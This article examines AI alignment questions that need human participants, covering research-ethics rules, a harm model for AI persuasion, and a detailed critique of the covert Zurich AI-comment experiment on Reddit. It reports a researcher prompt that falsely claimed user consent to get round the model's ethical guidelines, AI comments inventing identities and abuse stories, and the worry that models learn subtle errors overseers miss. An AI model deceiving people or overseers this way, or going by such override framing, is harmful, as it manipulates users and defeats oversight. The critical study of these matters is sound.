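# Alignment questions that need human participants: persuasion, manipulation, overreliance and misled overseers

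## Why some AI safety questions need people, and which rules then apply

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Most of its experiments are model-only, meaning that they test AI models and have no human participants. A researcher gives a set of prompts to a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), records the output, alters the model and runs the prompts again.

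Other questions about the same systems are about people: whether a chatbot changes how its users vote, whether people keep accepting its answers when their own judgement or a quick check would have served them better (overreliance), and whether a model can fool its overseer, the person who judges, approves or corrects its work. Answering these questions takes human-subjects research, which gathers data by intervening with living people or observing them. The ethics rules for such research long predate chatbots. A review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must often approve the study or declare it exempt before it starts. Participants ordinarily give informed consent, which means they agree to take part after learning what the study involves.

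### The case for experimenting on models

Some researchers see the ease of experimenting on models as a strong reason for optimism. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued this in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. "We can run large numbers of experiments to find the most effective interventions," they wrote. They argued that researchers can try each intervention in many simulated environments and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. Researchers can then wipe the model's memory, so that the next trial starts from exactly the same point and the model cannot adapt to the experimenters' methods. Belrose and Pope called this "very much unlike experiments in psychology and social science". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes this central passage and disputes much of the rest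 of the essay.

Their argument also rests on developers' greater access to what they are training. Developers control everything a model takes in, and an optimisation algorithm can calculate which adjustments to the model's internal parameters would produce the behaviour they want. Parents and teachers have only example, reward and punishment to influence a brain from outside, and they cannot read that brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies the insides of artificial neural networks, makes a similar comparison. The first advantage it lists is that researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, whereas neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons.

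Researchers also don't need a model's consent. They can lie to it, threaten it or pressure it ten thousand times without a committee's approval. If each failed idea uses up only computing time, alignment researchers ought to learn faster than scientists studying human minds ever have. Belrose and Pope add that each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next, so the advantage should last.

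Recent work supports much of this. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in 2026 that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten failures in AI models, including deception, while preserving the models' capabilities. For deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in an audit that tested behaviour over several turns of conversation. Such research needs a great many trials, and all its subjects are models.

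Byrnes's main reply is that a future AI system that keeps learning while it works will differ from the system researchers tested as soon as it learns something new, such as the day's news, and this puts the old results in question. Belrose answered in the comments that researchers can include that learning in the experiment by letting the system learn for a while in different environments. Her answer seems reasonable for short periods of learning but weaker for the years of learning Byrnes has in mind. Both are arguing about whether tests on an AI system reveal what that system will do.

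### When the thing measured is a change in a person

Even if Belrose and Pope are right about everything inside the model, some questions also depend on the people who use it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot talks patients out of taking their medicine. She can copy the chatbot and sort ten thousand of its arguments by type, but she still won't know how many patients would stop taking their medicine, because that depends on how they respond to the arguments.

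*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It defines manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A manipulation attempt succeeds only if somebody changes their view because of it, so success depends on both the model and the person. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, measures only what the model does. A second language model can play the person's part as a simulated user, but the results are then valid only to the extent that it responds as a person would.

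The objection also applies to model training, where human judgement often supplies the reward. In a comment under Byrnes's post, the AI researcher Sam Marks accepted the advantages in access, control and experiment that the optimists cite, but he worried about the gap between output that looks good to human evaluators and output they actually want. A model that earns its reward by looking good may learn to insert subtle errors that its overseers miss. Resetting the model, however many times, won't show whether overseers miss these errors, because that is a fact about the overseers.

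None of this applies to questions such as whether a model obeys a shutdown command or hides a goal its developers trained into it. Studies of influence may not always need new participants either. If an observable feature of a model's output reliably predicted its effect on people, researchers could establish the link once and then measure only the feature. Akbulut and colleagues hoped for such a measure, but found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far participants changed their minds.

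### A scheme for expected harm

It helps to split the harm from AI influence into four factors:

*expected harm = exposure × propensity × efficacy × severity*

Exposure is how often people, in ordinary use, encounter situations where the model could influence them. Propensity is how often the model attempts a given kind of influence in those situations. Efficacy is how much an attempt changes what people believe or do (in the example below, the share of attempts that change a decision). Severity is how much damage each successful attempt causes. The formula is only a way to sort evidence. Nobody has derived it from data, and it leaves out harms that appear only when many people shift slightly in the same direction.

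Take an invented chatbot that gives advice on household finances.

| Factor | Invented value | Running result | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 conversations a week | 1,000,000 occasions | Usage records |
| Propensity | An attempt in 0.2% of conversations | 2,000 attempts | Model-only experiments |
| Efficacy | 5% of attempts change a decision | 100 decisions | Studies with people |
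| Severity | $200 lost per changed decision | $20,000 a week | Following people up, or past records of similar losses |

Model-only experiments are good at measuring propensity, the second row. A developer can run the chatbot through a million test conversations in a day and measure propensity to several decimal places, provided the test prompts resemble what real users type. But if nobody has measured efficacy and reasonable guesses run from 0.5% to 20%, the weekly loss could still be anywhere from $2,000 to $80,000.

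Changing one factor can also change the other. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 attempts are crude and work 1% of the time, while 500 are subtle and work 17% of the time. The crude attempts cause 15 bad decisions and the subtle ones cause 85, for the same total of 100 as before. The developer then trains the model against manipulation, using a detector that catches only crude attempts. Propensity falls by three quarters, which a model-only test would show as a large improvement, but the subtle attempts still cause 85 bad decisions. Efficacy rises from 5% to 17% because the training removed the attempts that seldom worked.

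Severity can depend on efficacy in the same way. Suppose one user in ten is in financial trouble. Attempts on these users succeed 32% of the time, and each success costs the user $1,100. Attempts on everyone else succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs $100. Average efficacy is still 5%, and the average user would still lose $200 if an attempt succeeded. But people in trouble now account for 64 of the 100 weekly successes, and the weekly loss is $74,000. Someone who measured efficacy and severity separately, each on a typical sample, would report $20,000.

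For overseers, exposure becomes the number of outputs a person reviews, propensity the share that are wrong but convincing, efficacy the share of those that the person approves, and severity the harm an approved mistake causes. Overreliance may involve no attempt at influence, only a user who trusts a wrong output.

### The American rules

The American rules are based on the ethical principles in the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Congress had set up the commission after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to do so; informed consent follows from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks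 against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it, so it governs how researchers choose participants.

The commission also accepted incomplete disclosure, where a study hides something from its participants, if the research truly needs it, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers concealed and why.

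The federal regulation that gives these principles legal force is called the Common Rule because many departments adopted the same text. The health department's version is part 46 of title 45, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018). Much of it depends on the idea of minimal risk, which means harm or discomfort no more likely and no greater than a person ordinarily meets in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. This is an odd standard for research on AI influence, because daily life keeps changing. Ten minutes with an opinionated chatbot would have been unusual in 2018. As such conversations become more common, it gets easier to argue that a study containing one adds no unusual risk, whether or not the conversations are good for people.

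Some low-risk studies are exempt from full review. The one exemption written with behavioural experiments in mind covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and the data collection. In the wording that the Social Security Administration shares with the health department, the intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The researcher must also have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Examples include playing an online game and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. Researchers must also do one of three things to protect participants' data: record it so that nobody can readily identify them, show that disclosure would not harm them, or have the study's privacy arrangements pass a limited review.

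SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from the health department's advisory committee on human research, explains that review is likely to add little protection in such cases. Campbell University's *A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2019) reproduces the committee's reasons, which are that the risk is low and that the agreement in advance respects the participant's autonomy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.104* (2020), exempt research must still comply with that section and with the terms of its own category.

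A typical online persuasion study fits the exemption quite well. Adults agree to take part, state an opinion, talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and state their opinion again. But a study of whether AI persuasion lasts is designed to detect a lasting impact, and that impact is arguably adverse if the chatbot argued for something false. In that case, the study qualifies only if the researcher expects the effect to be small or can undo it afterwards.

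Ohio University's guide to the exemptions reproduces a further condition for studies that deceive participants about their nature or purposes. The exemption applies only if each participant authorises the deception in advance, after being told that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purposes or misled about them. The researchers need not reveal what the deception is, but the warning may still put people on their guard. Chatbot users at home get no such warning, so an exempt study could underestimate efficacy in ordinary use. This is a problem of external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the study's own conditions.

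Some designs cannot ask for agreement at all, such as one in which AI-written messages reach people who do not know that an experiment is under way, as University of Zurich researchers arranged on the discussion site Reddit. Under American rules a study like that would need a review board to waive informed consent, and the board would have to find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
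- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information or specimens, they could not practicably do the work without the identifying details;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare;
- whenever appropriate, participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

The last item is the closest the Common Rule comes to requiring a debriefing, and "whenever appropriate" leaves much of the decision to the board. The American Psychological Association's ethics code is stricter. It requires psychologists to explain any deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and to let participants withdraw their data.

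Of the four factors, these rules leave efficacy fairly open to study, at least in mild forms and with willing adults. They limit research on severity much more, since a researcher may not ruin anyone's finances to find out how much an AI's bad advice costs. They also restrict work with children and long studies of dependence, because neither is a brief intervention with adults. And they make it difficult to study people without their knowledge, though nearly everyone who uses a chatbot does so without expecting to be studied.

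### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The rule generally does not cover a study of chatbot users that a company pays for itself. If the company compares two versions of a chatbot only to see which keeps more subscribers, the test probably does not meet the definition of research either, however many people it includes.

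In the best-known example, Facebook altered the mix of emotional posts in the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 to see whether their own posts would become more positive or more negative. It did not ask for their consent beyond the general terms they had accepted on joining. Researchers at Cornell University took part in the study, but the university's review board concluded that the work fell outside its human research protection programme because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. The journal that published the results in 2014 added an expression of concern, noting that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

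Other obligations fill part of the gap. Many universities review all their research on people, regardless of who funds it, and many journals ask for evidence of ethical review before they publish. The Food and Drug Administration has its own consent and review rules for clinical trials of drugs and medical devices, including privately funded ones. Maryland extends the federal standards to all research on people in the state. Companies can also set up their own review boards, as Google DeepMind has done for its manipulation studies, with a board chaired by independent academics. Such a board may be strict, but the company decides whether to have one unless the law requires review.

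A university team that wants to show 500 consenting adults a manipulative chatbot, and debrief them afterwards, needs a review board's approval or at least an exemption. A company can release the same chatbot to millions of people without either, though consumer protection, privacy and liability law still apply. The difference is defensible, since the university team intends to manipulate people and the company presumably does not. Even so, the largest source of evidence on how AI changes people is mostly outside the system meant to protect research participants.

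### Europe and the AI Act's consent rule

The European Union has no single counterpart to the Common Rule for behavioural research. EU law regulates clinical trials of medicines directly, but oversight of other research depends on national law, university committees and funders' grant conditions. Some countries go further than the United States. Sweden's Ethical Review Act of 2003 requires approval for research that uses a method intended to affect a person physically or psychologically, a description that fits persuasion experiments well. The General Data Protection Regulation applies to both companies and universities across the EU, and it gives extra protection to data on political opinions, which many persuasion studies collect.

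The EU's AI Act adds its own narrow consent rule. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. An academic study that uses an ordinary commercial chatbot fits the first exclusion loosely, because the chatbot was not developed solely for research.

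The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires freely given informed consent before a person takes part in a real-world test outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme). The requirement applies to tests of high-risk AI systems under *Article 60* (SpringLex). High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and, more relevant here, systems intended to influence how people vote. The Act defines consent as agreement given after the person has been told about every aspect of the test relevant to their decision to participate. It is hard to see how a test that conceals its persuasive goal could meet that definition, whereas the American exemption allows the concealment if the participant agrees to it in advance.

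The consent rule has most likely applied since 2 August 2026, ahead of the main duties for the systems it concerns. That was the planned date, but a late amendment to the Act raised some doubt about it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the Act because technical standards and national supervision were running behind schedule. Its most consequential change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), was to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems. The testing rules are in a separate chapter of the Act, and the amendment widened them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* records that new provisions on real-world testing became applicable on 2 August, and the EU AI Act's *Article 60a* now lets member states allow such tests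 for AI in a further group of regulated products. A study of how a general-purpose chatbot changes its users' opinions on topics such as diet or investment would usually fall outside the consent rule, and would depend on data protection law and whatever ethical review the country or university requires.

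## The Reddit experiment on users who had not consented

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on Reddit, many under invented identities, and counted how often the comments changed somebody's mind. The people who read and answered them did not know that an AI had written them or that they were part of an experiment. Switzerland is outside the EU, and the plan went before a faculty ethics committee that could advise the team but not stop it.

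### Four months on r/ChangeMyView

The team chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, and every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. Posters can award a "delta" (Δ) to a comment that shifts their view. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of AI persuasion that uses the forum's posts, calls this award the forum's distinctive feature. The forum's rules ban bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments.

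The researchers summarised their methods and results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* They began by using a language model to filter out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023. They then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
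- **Community-aligned:** a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply, after further training on past comments that had earned deltas.

The first two conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to write replies. For each post, the system generated 16 candidates, and a model acting as judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

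The draft states that a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content. The team's plan, which the social scientist Kevin Munger quotes, allowed this review "before or shortly after" publication, so readers could see some comments before anyone had checked them.

The team started with 34 accounts, and Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them from other users within two weeks. The remaining 13 posted some 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averages 7,000, according to the researchers' replies to users, which Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* for the Washington Post. In their draft, the researchers note that no user ever voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing, and they take this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. Users may have noticed nothing, but Reddit had blocked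 most of the accounts early on.

Some of the comments concerned pit bulls and living with one's parents, while others relied on invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the first news report, reproduced a comment in which the account flippitjiBBer claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. Another account wrote "as a Black man" who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The forum's moderators also found an AI posing as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and one posing as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

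After the disclosure, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. In 42.9%, the AI commenter claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history as a survivor. In 64.7%, it appealed to first-hand experience, which it could not have had. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. These figures measure the system's propensity to make such claims. The Zurich team could have obtained similar ones without involving Reddit users, by running the same system on old posts and not publishing the replies.

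*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a prompt from the project's documents that forbade deception and "lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to make up a persona and share details of the persona's past experiences. The two parts of this instruction seem to conflict, because anyone who believes a made-up account of an assault has been deceived into thinking it happened.

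In a second prompt, the researchers told the model that inferred posters' personal traits that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it should therefore "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". None of the users had consented. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, Munger interprets the claim of consent as a lie meant to get around the model's built-in ethical guidelines. That is the most likely explanation, though the researchers' draft does not give their reason. A model-only experiment could easily test whether the model would have refused without the lie, by running the prompt with and without it and counting the refusals.

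### Three to six times the human rate

The draft's headline result is that all the AI conditions earned deltas at between three and six times the human rate.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The draft also ranked the AI against individual people who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies were in the 99th percentile, close to what the draft called "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks".

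Random assignment supports only the comparisons among the three AI conditions. The personalised replies did better than the generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points. With about 160 analysed posts in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is roughly eight points either way, so the experiment found no clear benefit from guessing who the posters were. The community-aligned replies did worse than both. That gap is somewhat larger than chance would readily produce, but a single retrained model wrote those replies and three different models wrote the others, so the gap could just as easily be due to the model as to the style.

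The comparison with human commenters is observational. Nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters, and the two groups differed in several ways that affect how often they earn deltas.

One problem with the comparison is that the AI accounts wrote about once per post, while human comments pile up under popular posts. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied has 1,532 AI comments in 1,515 discussions. In an invented example, one post draws 5 human comments, another draws 95, and each poster awards a single delta. The human rate is then 2 in 100, or 2%. But a comment of average quality has a 20% chance of winning the delta in the small discussion and about a 1% chance in the large one. A commenter of average skill who wrote once under each post would therefore expect deltas on roughly 10% of comments, five times the "human baseline". The draft does not contain the numbers needed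 to tell how large this effect was on the real forum. Comparing each AI comment with the human comments under the same post would have avoided the problem.

The AI also had advantages that have little to do with being an AI. Each of its comments was the best of 16 attempts, while the human average includes people who quickly wrote two lines. Munger considers the percentile ranking meaningless because the draft controls for neither effort nor truth. Willison separately suggested that debaters who are allowed to invent personal stories might beat debaters who stick to their own lives, whether the writer is a person or an AI. Researchers can't settle this with the released archive because it does not record which condition or model produced each comment.

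The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that was later deleted. If posters who had been persuaded were more likely to leave their posts up, the remaining sample exaggerates the AI's success. The deletions could also distort the comparison among the AI conditions if some kinds of reply made deletion more likely than others. Munger argues that the deletions could explain the entire effect.

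If the three conditions were about equal in size, the published figures imply that the 478 analysed posts produced about 70 deltas. If the deleted posts produced none, the overall rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a rate of 7.7%, which is lower than the draft's figure for any of the three conditions. So the deletions could account for around two thirds of the AI's apparent lead, but probably not all of it. Counting every deleted post as a failure also puts the AI at a disadvantage, since some posters will have removed their posts before they had time to award a delta. It is unclear from the draft how deleted posts were counted in the human baseline.

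The researchers credited a human comment with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which raises the human rate and so understates the AI's lead. They also checked whether that lead came from replying quickly, and reported that the result held.

Deltas are an odd measure of persuasion, even if they are counted perfectly. Posters award them publicly, in a community that prizes open-mindedness, and can do so for anything from a reversal of their view to a factor they had overlooked. Nobody asked the posters privately what they believed or checked again a month later. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, so the results may not apply to people who read the same comments under a news story. The team had no comparison group of posts without an AI comment, so it could not tell whether posters changed their minds more often than they would have anyway, or only gave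 the AI credit that would otherwise have gone to a human.

The AI comments probably earned deltas more often than the average human comment. This agrees with laboratory work, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney pointed out in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The estimate that they earned deltas three to six times as often is much less certain, and the experiment did not test whether an AI would be more persuasive than a person who put in as much effort and was equally free to make things up.

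### What the committee had reviewed

In Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), a university spokesperson said that the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the study in April 2024 as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called this one "exceptionally challenging" and made three non-binding recommendations: the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The draft states that the committee approved the study, which is a stronger claim than the university made.

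The researchers then broke the platform's rules and told participants nothing while the study was running. They had a reason for the secrecy, but the decision was left to the people who wanted to run the experiment. Switzerland's Human Research Act gives ethics committees binding powers, but it covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, so it would not ordinarily apply to a study of arguments on a web forum.

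The researchers also changed their plan after the review. According to CMV Mod Team's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the post in which the moderators disclosed the study, the committee had considered "values based arguments", but the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. They had also mentioned a provision for group applications, which lets a committee review several studies before the details of each are settled. The moderators thought this invited abuse, and the case supports their view. The committee may never have reviewed the profiling and false personal histories that caused most of the later anger.

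The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data, and asked to announce the experiment to the forum. The moderators instead asked for an apology and a promise not to publish. The researchers refused, and the moderators complained to the university. The university gave the project's leader a formal warning, but replied that the project "yields important insights", that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The university's committee added that it had no legal power to prevent publication. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

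### Whether the study had to be secret

The strongest case for the researchers is that people may behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion mostly paid people and told them they were in a study. Someone who expects to be persuaded may resist, and someone who is being paid may go along, but a propagandist's targets have no such warning. In comments that Ho quotes, the researchers wrote that consent-based experiments "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts". If the danger is hidden influence, an open study doesn't measure it, and society would learn how well it works only from the people who exploit it. The team also chose a forum whose users ask for counterarguments, kept its share of the traffic tiny, and planned to tell everyone afterwards.

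Later evidence gives the first part of this argument some support. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) tested a YouTube account that openly described itself as an AI. Some users replied and debated, but one answered only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot's hidden persuasion over eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Conventional experiments can evidently mislead, though in this case they exaggerated the danger. But that trial recruited its participants, so hidden persuasion can sometimes be studied on people who have agreed to be in a study.

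A recruited trial has limits too. Its participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, whereas the Zurich team wanted to know what happens when people believe they are talking to each other. The closest study with consent would ask forum members in advance whether they would accept a few months in which some comments might come from an AI. Asking would make them somewhat more guarded, but a vague warning about the coming months is much weaker than one at the start of a ten-minute experiment.

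The moderators preferred the approach OpenAI had taken, which tested models on a downloaded copy of the forum's data and involved no unsuspecting users. This design is useful for ranking arguments, but it doesn't replace the field experiment, because judges who rate replies to somebody else's post have no opinion of their own at stake. Language models would be an even worse substitute as judges. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which also used the forum's public posts, found that models and people differ systematically in which arguments change their minds.

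So the researchers were right that every open alternative would have lost something, but their design made poor use of the secrecy. It had no condition in which users knew that the writer was an AI, so it could not show how much difference not knowing made. The researchers could also have hidden the AI without letting it invent a rape. Banning personal histories in the prompt would have removed the worst comments and made the comparison with honest human commenters fairer.

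Critics also disputed that the harm was small. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado, wrote that deceiving people in this way "is not 'low risk'" and that the reaction on the forum was evidence of harm. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum as a whole, and asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Both statements appear in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers had answered that none of the AI-generated comments advocated harmful positions, but according to The Atlantic, one comment argued that the theory of a "controlled demolition" on 9/11 had some merit.

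Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, took a middle position. She told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but called informed consent a cornerstone of ethical research and stressed the importance of engaging with communities when planning a study. The moderators had been open to such contact, and pointed to a list of earlier studies they had helped with. They objected that this team had neither asked first nor limited itself to observing. They say they would have refused a request to post undisclosed AI comments. Since they were the people best placed to speak for the forum, avoiding their refusal is a weak reason for not asking.

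### The waiver criteria applied

The Common Rule's five conditions for waiving consent are a reasonable standard for judging the Zurich team, although American rules did not govern it. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist who sits on Switzerland's national advisory commission, described a similar checklist in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

Most of the comments probably posed only minimal risk. Strangers on Reddit argue, exaggerate and lie every day, and a reply about pit bulls adds no risk beyond that. The trauma stories are harder to classify that way. Hurst thought the fake trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. Even if they do on an anonymous forum, a user who answers a false account of abuse with a true one has revealed something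 painful to a machine, and the researchers' review of the AI's comments could not prevent such replies.

The researchers' case for a waiver is strongest on the requirement that the study be impracticable without one. They could not have asked each poster for consent and then studied them unawares fifteen minutes later. But forum members could conceivably have agreed in advance, and the likely obstacle was that the moderators would say no. If a review board treated an expected refusal as impracticability, it would be waiving consent for the studies people least want to join.

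**Identifiable information.** Reddit posts are public and most users write under pseudonyms, so a board might decide that this requirement did not apply. The profiles are a less clear case, because they contained guesses about ethnicity and politics that the users had not necessarily published. Only the personalised condition needed the profiles, so a cautious board could have approved the generic condition alone.

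**Rights and welfare.** The study fares worst on this condition. Users had joined a forum whose published rules banned undisclosed AI, and Reddit's own rules forbid misleading impersonation. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined because the forum seemed "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", told Ho that he felt violated. The waiver excuses researchers from asking permission, but it is hard to justify applying it to people who have already collectively refused, even if one could argue that a forum rule creates an expectation and not a right.

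The researchers planned a debriefing and approached the moderators, so they partly met the condition that participants be informed afterwards. But users learned the facts nearly six weeks later from moderators who were campaigning against the study, and a forum notice reaches only people who still read the forum. Under Hurst's checklist, participants should also be told why the researchers did not ask for their consent and be given the chance to withdraw their data.

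On this reading, an American board could have approved a smaller study with generic replies and no invented personal histories, if it accepted that getting consent in advance was impracticable and was willing to overlook the forum's rules. It should not have approved the study that took place. Hurst, who found it difficult to judge the study in hindsight, would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing. She doubted that she would have foreseen an AI posing as an abuse victim. The American conditions don't address permission from a community because they protect individual participants, but much of the damage the moderators described was to the community as a whole.

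### What followed

Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and Lee announced that the company was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. He did not say publicly what the demands were, but 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company was considering legal action. In 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed listed the consequences as the bans, the formal warning and the removal of the draft, and mentioned no lawsuit.

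Within days of the disclosure, the researchers dropped their plans to publish. The university said this was their own decision. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) noted that they had apologised by late May. The university never named them. One of them wrote to Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich colleague who studies AI disinformation and opposed the covert design, saying that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

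The faculty's ethics committee announced that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. This addresses the missing permission, but the committee's opinions remain advisory unless the university also changes the committee's powers. A team that ignored the recommendation to follow the platform's rules could therefore also ignore a recommendation to consult the moderators.

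Other researchers, including Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology, feared that the uproar would harm scholars who use conventional methods. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the study without reservation in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). It said that after earlier scandals, including Facebook's experiment on its users' news feeds, companies had cited unethical research as a reason to restrict outside scientists while continuing to experiment on users themselves. The coalition thought companies were probably already running many more such AI experiments with less oversight, and it asked regulators to make digital experiments on the public transparent, whoever conducts them.

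Jaidka and Ahmed suggested rules more specific to the case. Future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult communities and be open about AI authorship, and may need to explicitly ban impersonating identities in forums for debate. The ban would restrict researchers the least of the three, since they could still study hidden AI authorship.

Reddit tightened its detection of automated accounts after the incident and promised more checks that its users are human. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Reddit still asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when it already suspects otherwise. Someone who didn't intend to publish could still attempt what the Zurich team did, and would have no reason to tell the moderators afterwards.

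## Persuasion trials with consenting participants

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from people who agreed to be in a study. Usually they rate a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Because everyone outside the control group talks to a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, such a trial fixes exposure and propensity and measures only efficacy.

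### Which changes made chatbots more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Their three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The team came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

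The average persuasive condition moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100. Part of this came from the back-and-forth. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added almost 3 more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
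|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

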